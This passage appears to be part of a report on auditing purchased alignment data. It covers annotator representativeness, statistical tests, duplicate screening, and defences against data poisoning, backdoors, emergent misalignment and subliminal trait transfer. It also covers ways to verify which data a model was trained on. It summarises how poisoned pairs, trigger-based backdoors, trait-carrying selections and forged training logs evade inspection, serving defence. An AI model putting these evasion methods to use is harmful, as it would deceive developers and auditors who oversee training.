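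For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models and rated the answers. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because rankings from only 100 people varied a lot and the regional groups were not much bigger. The groups were also unbalanced, since most of the African participants were South African and more of the Asian participants were born in Israel than in India, Japan, South Korea and China combined. A clause that requires "annotators from Asia" should therefore name the countries.

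The choice of annotators affected who benefited. In simulations with the American participants, a model chosen by 100 white people suited the population as a whole slightly better than one chosen by a representative sample of 100, but it suited non-white people worse. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice no more than 45% of the time, so representative annotators don't produce labels that suit everyone.

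Annotators can't choose an answer that nobody offers them, so a standard with a clause about annotators also needs one about the responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study behind the large preference data set mentioned earlier, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

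Safety labels also vary between groups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated five-person panels judging images. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 bias-related items that other raters passed as safe. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) sorted raters into four groups by the prevailing values of their countries. In most of the data sets tested, roughly 10% of the items would be labelled unsafe by only one of the four groups. A stricter threshold lowered this to about 3%, which is the safer figure to rely on because under the looser rule two "unsafe" votes out of three could decide a group's verdict.

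An inspector can rarely check any of this on existing data. From 1,062 candidate records, Saakyan and colleagues found only eight safety data sets that report both the raters' demographics and where they come from. The French government's chatbot comparison site may add broad user categories, but only for users who opt in, according to *compar:IA* (2026). A buyer who wants to check the 200 annotators has to ask for their characteristics before the work starts.

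### Testing declared shares

Suppose the contract declares the age distribution of the buyer's users and requires the 200 annotators to match it:

| Age | Declared share | Expected annotators | Actual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 40% | 80 | 100 |
| 35–54 | 35% | 70 | 70 |
| 55 and over | 25% | 50 | 30 |

A goodness-of-fit test asks whether a random draw from the declared population could easily have produced these numbers. With $O_i$ for the actual number in each group and $E_i$ for the expected number, the inspector calculates:

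$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}=\frac{20^2}{80}+\frac{0^2}{70}+\frac{20^2}{50}=13$$

With three groups, a random draw would give a test statistic above 6.0 only 5% of the time and one of 13 or more about 0.15% of the time, so the annotators fail the test.

The test must count annotators rather than labels. If the three groups had 82, 70 and 48 annotators, $\chi^2$ would be 0.13, an excellent fit. An inspector who treated their 50,000 labels as 50,000 independent people would inflate $\chi^2$ 250-fold to 32.5 and reject the file because of a two-annotator discrepancy. With a small panel, the test can miss a large imbalance. Twenty annotators with the same lopsided shares as in the table would give a $\chi^2$ of only 1.3 and pass.

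A distance between the two distributions avoids both problems. The simplest is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the actual shares $p_i$ and the declared shares $q_i$:

$$d=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

For the table it is (10 + 0 + 10)/2, or 10 percentage points, so a tenth of the annotators would have to belong to a different group for a perfect match. The inspector knows the age of every annotator, so the figure is exact and the contract can cap it, say at 5 points. The contract has to name the formula, because there are many. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 60 data-quality measures for medical AI, lists 18 for distributions alone.

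The reference matters even more than the formula. *PALMs* (2026) builds preference pairs from the five-country data set, and 33% of them come from India. Against equal shares for the five countries, the distance is 13 points, with India over-represented. India has about two-thirds of the five countries' combined population, so against population the distance is about 35 points and India is under-represented. (*PALMs* trains a separate model for each country, so the imbalance does no harm there.)

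The inspector should calculate the distance for labels as well as for annotators. If the buyer had the 50 older annotators it wanted but each labelled only 100 pairs, they would be 25% of the annotators and supply 10% of the labels.

The contract also has to list the characteristics on which the sample must match the population. *Cultivating Pluralism* calls its survey nationally representative, but describes part of its data set only as "balanced", because those annotators match on age, gender and ethnicity but not on education or region. A sample can also have the right share of women and the right share of older people, yet include no older women. But matching every combination soon becomes impossible. Kirk and colleagues calculated that a sample of 300 would need 0.83 of a person for one combination of age, gender and ethnicity.

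A recruiter's promise of a representative sample needs to be checked by calculation. Kirk and colleagues bought such samples for Britain and the United States, compared them with the census, and found that the American one had too many white people and too many middle-aged people. After they dropped participants to improve the match, some groups were still about 7 percentage points off. The recruiter's records also had errors. The project screened for people living in their country of birth, but 12% of participants said in the survey that they did not.

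Matching demographics also does less to make raters' views representative than buyers may expect. Saakyan and colleagues found that demographics explained on average about 5% of the variation between raters, and cultural background a similar amount. People who match the population in age, gender and ethnicity can still hold unusual views.

### Prompts in the set and prompts in use

For the 10,000 demonstrations, the natural reference is what users ask. If the buyer already runs a chatbot, the inspector can draw 1,000 prompts at random from a stated three months of its logs and sort them by topic:

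| Topic | Prompts in use | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30% | 45% |
| Programming | 25% | 30% |
| Factual questions | 25% | 15% |
| Personal advice | 15% | 10% |
| Other | 5% | 0% |

The distance is 20 points, so the vendor would have to replace 2,000 demonstrations to match the logs. Sampling error accounts for a little of this distance. Even if the demonstrations matched the logs perfectly, the measured distance would average about 2 points with a sample of 1,000 and about 8 with a sample of 100.

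The distance depends on the choice of topics, because splitting a topic can raise it but never lower it. Letting software find the topics doesn't remove that choice. When Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts in PRISM automatically, 70% fell into 22 topics and the other 30% fitted none of them. The parties should agree on the topics and the sorting instructions before anyone sees the result.

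A close match isn't always desirable. PRISM asked people to raise controversial subjects in order to study disagreement, and a buyer may want extra demonstrations on rare but dangerous medical questions. The contract can state the shares the buyer wants, and the inspector then measures how far the data differs from them.

### Estimating what is missing

A list of categories can't reveal how much lies outside it. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a partial answer. If $N_1$ is the number of categories that appear exactly once among $n$ items, the probability that the next item belongs to an unseen category is approximately:

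$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose the vendor drew the 1,000 harmful prompts at random from real traffic, and reviewers sort them into narrow kinds of harm. If 40 kinds appear only once, the next harmful prompt has about a 4% chance of being of a new kind. This is because 40 of the 1,000 prompts, or 4%, are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 999. If another 25 kinds appear exactly twice, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way.

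The estimate depends heavily on how finely reviewers divide the categories. *TSHA* (2026), a data set about physical dangers in images and video, began with 12,720 mentions of hazards in 12,487 different phrases, which its developers merged into 64 types. If each phrase is a category, at least 96% of the mentions use a phrase that appears only once, so the estimate implies that the next mention will almost certainly belong to a new category. With the 64 types, the estimate can't exceed 0.5%.

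The estimate also assumes a random draw. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a target count for each subcategory and adds prompts to those that fall short. A file made this way would have few categories with only one prompt, so the estimate would be close to zero even if its developers had overlooked many harms. For such a file, the inspector should take a random sample of live harmful prompts and count how many belong to categories the file lacks.

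### What a program can check on the whole file

A program can check every item for missing fields, duplicates and overlap with test data, once the drafter has defined them.

Each preference pair in the purchase should have a prompt, two responses, a label and an annotator code. If 2,000 pairs lack the code, 99.2% of all fields are still filled, but nobody can trace 4% of the pairs to an annotator. A limit on missing values in each field is therefore safer than an average across all fields. Whether a gap matters depends on how the buyer will use the data. Lenin and colleagues found that 830,180 of the 1,910,372 rows in PolyGuardMix, a public multilingual safety set, had no response. They dropped those rows because their classifier judges responses, but a buyer training a prompt classifier could have kept them.

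Whole pairs can be missing too. The delivered file won't show this, so the buyer needs to compare it with the vendor's log of assigned work. If the vendor assigned 53,000 pairs and delivered 50,000, the buyer should ask whether the vendor dropped the other 3,000 because annotators disagreed on them.

The number of duplicates in a dataset depends on which fields have to match. In the PolyGuardMix rows that have a response, 96.6% of responses are unique, so about 3% of the rows are repeats when compared by response. But there are only about 660,000 prompts for the 1,080,192 responses, so about 39% of the rows are repeats when compared by prompt. Having several responses to one prompt is useful for training a response classifier.

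To keep test questions out of their training data, Lenin and colleagues compared hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from a text. Two inspectors will always get the same result, but adding one comma changes the fingerprint and hides the match. The team therefore also screened for near-duplicates, which requires judgment about how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I pick a lock on my own front door?" use 11 different words between them and share 6, a similarity of 55%, so they would count as duplicates with a limit of 50% but not with a limit of 80%.

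The same similarity score can mean different things in different files. *HaloGuard 1.0* deliberately pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic in similar words, so that the classifier learns to recognise intent. A strict duplicate filter might delete half of each pair. Translations cause the opposite error, because a program that compares words would not match the ten language versions of an XSafety query. The contract should specify the software and the similarity threshold, exempt deliberate pairs by name, and have the panel judge a sample of the cases near the threshold.

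Training data that shares no items with a test may still not be independent of it. Lenin and colleagues designed their second batch of training data partly around the mistakes their classifier had made on the six public tests. They excluded the test items, but the classifier's later scores on those tests may still overstate its performance. Davenport lists "semantic independence of testing data" as a topic in the European draft. To check for such independence, an inspector would need to know how the data was produced.

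### When the list goes out of date

Nobody can list every future harm or every future user. A file can match its list perfectly and be useless against a scam that someone invents next month, and this is a good reason to distrust a certificate that says only "full coverage". It is a weaker reason to give up on lists, because a contract can give the list a date and require the parties to update it:

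The file contains at least 50 confirmed harmful prompts for each hazard in the March 1, 2027 version of Annex B. Every six months, the buyer draws 400 harmful prompts at random from its logs. If more than 12 fit no hazard in Annex B, the buyer adds the missing hazards, and the vendor supplies 50 prompts for each within 60 days at an agreed price.

This test calls for an update about 6% of the time if 2% of harmful prompts in use fall outside the list, and about 96% of the time if 5% do. The buyer can't draw only from prompts that the classifier has already flagged, because the classifier is most likely to miss new kinds of harm. If 5% of the traffic is harmful, the buyer has to read about 8,000 prompts to find 400 harmful ones.

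Random draws will also miss harms that are rare or that nobody has tried yet. The HaloGuard developers attack their own classifiers every week to find new weaknesses, and a contract could require the buyer to add to its hazard list any hazard that such attacks or a reported incident reveal. Like the list, the target population needs a date because it can change. If the buyer launches its chatbot in Brazil, the declared shares of annotators change, and the vendor has to recruit Brazilians for the next delivery. The verdict on the earlier file stands because the inspector judged it against the list and shares in force at the time.

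## Defects that a random sample will miss

If someone plants 100 harmful pairs among the 50,000 purchased, an inspector who draws 440 pairs at random has about a 59% chance of drawing at least one of them, and may not recognise it. In several experiments, a few hundred bad items in a large file were enough to give a model a hidden behaviour. In other experiments, a model picked up a trait from data in which no single item was wrong, so reading the whole file would probably have revealed nothing.

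### The chance of meeting a rare defect

Let a file of $N$ items contain $k$ defective ones, and let the inspector draw $n$ items at random. Any one defective item escapes the draw with probability $1-n/N$, so all $k$ escape with probability close to $(1-n/N)^k$. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^k\approx 1-e^{-nk/N}$$

The exponential form is accurate when the sample is a small part of the file. The sampling plan for the purchase requires about 440 draws to get 308 decidable pairs. With 100 planted pairs, the exponent is 440 × 100/50,000, or 0.88, which gives the 59%.

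| Planted pairs among 50,000 | Chance that 440 draws include at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 47,500 |
| 10 | 8% | about 12,900 |
| 100 | 59% | about 1,500 |
| 250 | 89% | about 600 |

A sample meant to catch a fixed number of planted pairs has to grow with the file, unlike one meant to estimate an error rate. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 planted pairs among 5 million, an inspector would have to draw about 150,000 pairs.

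The reviewers must also recognise the defect. If they recognise only half of the planted pairs they see, the inspector must halve $k$ in the formula, and the chance of discovery falls to 36% with 440 draws and 78% with 1,500. If they recognise none, they would not find the defect even by reading all 50,000 pairs.

A file may pass even if the panel recognises a defect in it, because the plan tolerates ten errors. Suppose a file has 700 wrong labels among its 35,000 decidable pairs, and someone adds 100 planted pairs whose labels the panel would unanimously reject. The error rate rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, and the chance of passing falls only from 95% to about 90%. A contract therefore needs a separate rule for suspected tampering, under which one confirmed case should suspend acceptance and start a search of the whole file for similar items, whatever the error count.

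### A few hundred poisoned items

Data poisoning means adding or altering training items to change how a model behaves. The change is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of poisoned pretraining data up to that time. The researchers trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used far more clean text for the larger ones. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

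Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the buyer's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and did about as well as usual on standard benchmarks. Staying under Kearns and Li's limit would therefore not protect the buyer, because that limit concerns overall accuracy, which a backdoor barely affects.

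Anthropic describes the pretraining backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, and that their pretraining backdoors did not survive a small-scale version of post-training. These results are less reassuring for an alignment training set, because developers use it late and may do little training afterwards.

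Preference data are vulnerable too. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes adding 2,000 poisoned pairs to Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, or 4.6% of the preference pairs. *SAFER* (2025), which reviews such attacks, cites later ones that succeeded with much less. One inserted 0.5% poisoned pairs and another flipped 0.3% of the labels. In the purchase, those shares would be 250 pairs and 150 labels, both fewer than the 700 wrong labels in a file at the acceptable rate. Souly and colleagues did not test preference pairs, so it is unclear whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs matters more.

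### Narrow faults that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to coding requests, all with security flaws that the answers did not mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car repair. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, and reviewers are more likely to miss it. When they mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a sharp fall in performance and safety with 10% bad data, but the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning,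 so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the fall.

Lower shares of bad data can do damage that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary chat mixed with insecure code. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Models trained on data with only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment. In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

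A random sample can catch defects that occur at rates like these if the reviewers know what to look for. If 5% of the purchase's 10,000 demonstrations contained insecure code, a sample of 308 would include about 15 insecure demonstrations. Reviewers who checked only that the code runs would approve all 15. The contract needs a written rule about security flaws, and the reviewers need to be able to find them.

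Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but argues that it is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect quirks of the data sets and tests. The usual measure may also react to data that is strange but harmless, in which case a bad score does not show that the vendor supplied anything harmful. In *Position* (2026), a model trained on harmless but odd aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of its coherent responses, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used insecure code.

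### Traits that pass through harmless data

Subliminal learning is harder for an inspector to handle because the data contain no visible fault. In the original experiments, published in *Nature* in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. The student often acquired the trait. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same parameters, a small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

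van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and confirmed the effect, though it was uneven. One student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait, and some of the animals they tried became less popular after training. A simple classifier that tried to tell the teacher's number lists from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing.

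Studies disagree about when the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model and leaving its original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the trait disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when they changed the model's standing instructions. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them.

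Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred a trait from teacher to student when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data or architecture. Among students that beat every control, the typical gain in the target preference was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 2.5 points between the Pythia and OLMo families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo with number lists. A buyer can fairly conclude that using a different base model greatly reduces the risk, but not that it removes the risk.

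Another experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests why reading items one at a time can miss defects. They replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. No single list contained anything wrong or unusual, but together the lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in a small Pythia model, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

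Suppose the number 742 appears in 1.2% of a biased model's lists and 1.0% of an unbiased model's. In 10,000 lists, it would appear about 120 times instead of 100, a difference of two standard deviations. An inspector who compared a thousand numbers this way would find dozens of differences that large by chance. The inspector would also need lists from an unbiased version of the same model to make the comparison.

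The effect also occurs in ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. The student model's preference for dolphins still rose by 19 points, and by 18 when the text contradicted that preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and backdoors can also pass this way between models that share a base.

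Preference labels can also carry a trait. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write five number lists for each prompt. A judge model with a favourite animal chose the best and worst lists, which produced 50,000 pairs, as many as in the purchase. Training the neutral model on a portion of these pairs raised its preference for cats by 5.5 points, and reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9 points, so the labels themselves carried the signal. The results for other animals were less consistent. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's trait can reach a student through numerical scores alone.

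The hardest case for an error-rate requirement uses real preference data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a published method to select 25,000 pairs from about 740,000 that would together push a model towards flattery or malice. The selected pairs appear to have nothing to do with either trait, yet training on them strengthened the intended trait in all five models tested, four of which were unrelated to the model that guided the selection. A vendor could select pairs this way from a file in which every label is right. The measured error rate would be zero, but training on the pairs would still make the buyer's model more prone to flattery.

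### Screening every item

A program that reads the whole file doesn't depend on which pairs happen to be sampled. If it catches 90% of the 100 planted pairs and wrongly flags 3% of the others, it will flag 90 planted pairs and about 1,500 harmless ones. Reviewers who read those roughly 1,590 pairs would see 90 planted ones, while a random sample of the same size would contain about three.

A screening program can verify that the file contains few items of a kind it recognises, but it may miss a new kind of defect completely. Planted items often resemble each other, so a program that catches 10% of them on average may miss all 100 in a file, whereas it would almost certainly catch at least one if its chances of catching each were independent. The inspector should also have a program compare items, because a phrase that looks odd in one pair may recur in 100 pairs with the same strange result.

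A program has to examine the whole file to find a trait spread across it. Hu and colleagues built SALVE, a program that searches for the written instruction that would make the model most likely to produce the data. Given number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal, SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while a language model that looked at examples and proposed instructions never did. SALVE also detected the flattery or malice in the selected preference pairs for almost all the models, though not in every run. On randomly chosen pairs, it nearly always returned a bland instruction. It was much less reliable when the researchers had built the trait into the teacher's internal activity instead of giving the teacher an instruction.

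SALVE can give the buyer a specific suspected defect to investigate, but a negative result does not show that the file is free of defects. The inspector also needs access to a model's internal workings, and the result can change depending on the model.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method for detecting traits that nobody has thought to look for. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several data sets from one teacher model, then look for a change that is nearly identical in every copy. They expect different tasks to teach different skills, while the teacher's trait should appear each time. Because the method always returns some common change, whether or not a trait exists, they present it as a screening procedure. They have tested it only on animal preferences, with data for seven tasks. The purchase has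 three files, which may be too few, and the same model may not have generated them all.

### Reviewing every safety label

The buyer could pay people to check every label on the 20,000 safety prompts. At the earlier price of $1.30 a judgment, one reviewer per prompt would cost $26,000 and three would cost $78,000. China's GB/T 45674 already requires a second person to approve every safety annotation.

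A full review verifies that a qualified person has judged every label, and it gives an exact count of the labels that person rejected, but the judgments can still be wrong. If 100 harmful prompts are labelled "harmless" and a reviewer catches 90% of wrong labels, about ten will remain mislabelled. A prompt-by-prompt review also can't detect a trait that comes from how someone selected the prompts. Full review is worth the money for the 1,000 prompts labelled "harmful", and for any small category in which one missed item could be serious.

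### Controlling who can add data

The average annotator in the purchase labels 250 pairs, which is also the number of documents that compromised every model in the pretraining experiments. Documents and pairs are not equivalent, but one dishonest annotator could plausibly supply enough items to matter. With a cap of 50 pairs per person, planting 250 would take at least five people, but the vendor would have to hire 1,000 annotators instead of 200.

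The people who write or import prompts and responses need closer control than those who only choose labels, because they can put any text into the file. An inspector can check identity records, access permissions and the log of every addition, and can confirm that a second person approved each bulk import. With these records, the inspector can verify that only authorised accounts changed the data, but not what an authorised person intended or whether someone else was using the account. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied this much less than the poisoning of public web pages.

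### Declaring the models behind the data

If a vendor declares which models wrote the synthetic data, the buyer can test those models for unwanted traits, as *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* suggests, and train a different base model.

The declaration should also cover models that labelled, scored, filtered or selected items, since a judge or a selection method can pass on a trait without generating any of the text. It should name each model's base model and the models that supplied its own training data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through successive generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones, so a declaration that names only the last model in the chain could miss the source.

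A declaration establishes only what the vendor has promised. A cryptographic record can tie the declaration to a particular file, but it can't show that the declaration is true. If the vendor rents a commercial model, it may not know which earlier models that one was built from. Even if the declaration is honest and complete, the buyer still has to find a trait in the generating model, which may also have a backdoor.

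### Testing the trained model

Instead of inspecting the data, the buyer could test the model trained on them. This is the only substitute that measures the behaviour the buyer cares about, and it can catch effects that cannot be seen in any single item. But it verifies that behaviour only for the kinds of prompts tested. If a backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger, a tester who does not know the trigger will see the model refuse harmful requests.

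Further training can make a fault harder to find without removing it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 120 good coding examples almost completely suppressed misalignment on their test. Dubiński and colleagues gave a misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and it then looked nearly normal on the standard questions. But with the coding instruction in the prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned. A tester would need about 730 answers without a fault, all to the right kind of prompt, to rule out a rate that low with 95% confidence.

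The choice of what to measure also affects which defects a test finds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen fine-tuning sets and found that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide a large change in one behaviour, such as deception. The rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models sometimes moved further towards a different trait than towards the teacher's own, so a test for the declared trait alone could miss the effect.

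Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning. The OpenAI team found a feature associated with toxic characters that became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in the model that reveal the subject, and that mixing in ordinary chat weakens them. Both methods work best when the bad data are concentrated and the inspector can compare the model before and after training.

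A clause for the purchase could combine ordinary prompts with prompts that resemble the data:

Before training, the parties fix the questions, the judge model, the threshold and the behaviours to report. Half the questions come from a standard test, and the other half copy the subjects, formats and standing instructions found in the delivered file. The buyer trains three copies of its model on the delivered file and three on a trusted file of the same size, then collects 2,000 answers from each group for each half of the questions. If, in either half, the rate of any listed behaviour is more than one percentage point higher in the models trained on the delivered file than in those trained on the trusted file, the buyer suspends acceptance and investigates.

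The trusted file matters because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the data are good. Repeating the training shows how much results vary by chance. The one-point margin is an example, and the parties should widen it if copies trained on the same file differ by nearly that much. The clause calls for an investigation instead of a rejection because harmless but unusual data can also raise the score.

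## Showing that the audited data are the data used in training

An audit certifies a file, but rules about training data usually concern the data a model learned from. Suppose the 50,000 preference pairs pass inspection and the developer trains a preference model. A regulator, or one of the developer's customers, now has an audit report and a finished model, but no evidence that the model was trained on the audited pairs. At this stage the motive to cheat also shifts from the vendor to the developer, who could show a clean file and train on a cheaper or less lawful one.

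The developer might add pairs after the audit, drop some, train on a second, undisclosed file, or repeat some pairs more than others. Suppose 2% of the labels on the 35,000 decidable pairs are wrong, but 10% are wrong on the 2,000 of those pairs that concern medicine. If the developer uses the medical pairs ten times each and the rest once, 4.7% of the decidable labels that enter training are wrong. A check on which pairs the developer used would not detect this, because the developer used every audited pair and no others. The requirement therefore has to cover the whole sequence of pairs that enters training, including repeats and weights.

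### Fixing the file before anyone samples it

The parties in the purchase already record a checksum of the file. A Merkle tree also identifies the file's exact contents, and it lets the developer reveal one pair at a time. A program hashes each of the 50,000 pairs, then hashes the results two at a time until a single hash, the root, remains after 16 rounds. To show that a pair was in the file, the developer reveals the pair and 16 other hashes, which total about half a kilobyte, and anyone can recompute the root. Finding a different pair that fits the same root is practically impossible. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, also include each item's source, licence and preprocessing code in its hash, so nobody can change those details later without changing the root.

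As with the checksum, the developer has to publish the root before the lottery that selects the audit sample. This commits the developer to the file but doesn't show that anyone trained on it. A developer could also commit to two files and give the auditor whichever is more favorable, so the contract should require one published root for each named model.

### Handing over a training transcript

In 2021 researchers proposed "proof-of-learning", in which the trainer saves copies of the model (checkpoints) during training and a verifier re-runs some of the training between them. *SciCheck* (2026) recounts how later researchers forged logs that pass this check using less computation than honest training. One method starts from a supposedly random model that is already close to the finished one.

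Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a method called proof-of-training-data to block such forgeries. The developer hands over a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. A hash of the whole data set becomes the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item changes both, so the developer can't choose items that push the model in a planned direction at a planned point in training. In fine-tuning, most of the starting weights come from the base model, so the seed mainly fixes the order.

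The verifier then looks for traces of the data in the checkpoints. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen, so at the checkpoint after each stretch of data, its loss on that stretch should drop relative to its loss on text held out of training. Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, using 1% of the data, and could distinguish honest runs from runs where the trainer had secretly skipped 5% of a stretch. If a stretch looks suspicious, the verifier re-runs it and compares the resulting weights.

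The verifier needs access to the data, weights and code, as well as hardware that can repeat part of the run. The method can miss a modest number of items added within a few stretches of the run, which is enough to create a backdoor. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during training. Data that arrive in instalments are less of a problem because each new batch can have its own seed.

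The memorisation test later failed a harder trial. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B while adding to each update a push towards chosen wrong answers, made as strong as possible while still passing the test. The attack changed 86% of the targeted answers, the same share as with no test. The trial used the memorisation test without the re-running that Choi and colleagues pair it with, so the result counts against using the test alone to save computation.

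Su and colleagues check the data by re-running parts of the training. The company doing the training commits to its checkpoints before a random draw selects the intervals that a committee will replay. Because of rounding, honest replays differ slightly between chips, so the committee compares gradients (the directions in which the data push the weights) and allows for the differences seen in honest runs. None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried got past this check in the replayed intervals.

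Because the committee replays only a random sample of the training run, it can miss cheating confined to a small part of it. In the main cost example, a run of one million updates is divided into 500 intervals, and the committee replays 25. It has a 93% chance of catching cheating spread over 50 intervals, but a 5% chance if the cheating is confined to one. The trainer therefore pays a deposit, about $493 in this example, and loses it if the run fails the check. That may deter someone who wants to save on computing, but someone who stood to gain $100,000 from a planted behaviour, with a 5% chance of detection, would need to have about $2 million at stake. The design also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it does not keep the data private in a dispute.

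### Proving a statistic without showing the data

A developer may be willing to prove one fact about a data set but unwilling to share the data. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, call this kind of proof "property attestation" and describe three ways to do it.

The cryptographic version splits every value into two random-looking shares and sends them to two servers that must not collude. Suppose the buyer wants to know how many of the 200 annotators are 55 or older. Each annotator's record holds a 1 if they are and a 0 if they aren't, and all sums wrap around at 1,000. A 1 might be split into 418 and 583, which add up to 1,001, or 1 after wrapping, but neither share reveals anything alone. Each server adds up its own 200 shares, and only the two totals together give the answer, which is 30 in the earlier table.

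The servers also have to train the model jointly on the same shares. Otherwise the developer could pass the count with one data set and train on another. Joint training takes a lot of computation.

A second version needs less computation and examines only the finished model. The verifier trains many small models on data with and without the required property, then trains a classifier to tell them apart from the weights of the first layer. This test can wrongly accept or reject too many models, so the third version combines the two. For example, a developer who fails this test can ask for the cryptographic one. The experiments used small models for tasks such as classifying X-rays of hands, and a classifier probably could not infer the ages of annotators from the weights of a large language model.

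Property attestation works well for the exact counts in a requirement, such as the share of prompts labelled "harmful". It can't establish that those labels are right, and if the vendor recorded a false age, the count will include it.

### Records signed by secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program can run without interference even from the machine's operating system. The chip can sign a statement that a particular program, identified by its hash, produced a particular result. In *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), the program trains the model and has the chip sign a record that ties the hashes of the data, training settings and model design to the finished weights. Anyone can check the signature later without seeing the data.

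The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and inspect the program, since a signed record of a program that downloads extra data is worthless. Su and colleagues cite recent work in which AI programs on such hardware could still be attacked through the chip's internal workings or the host machine. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call the approach highly efficient but suitable only where the parties can make assumptions about the hardware's operator. Such assumptions are hard to make here because the developer under suspicion usually owns the machine. Renting it from a neutral data center would help.

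### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

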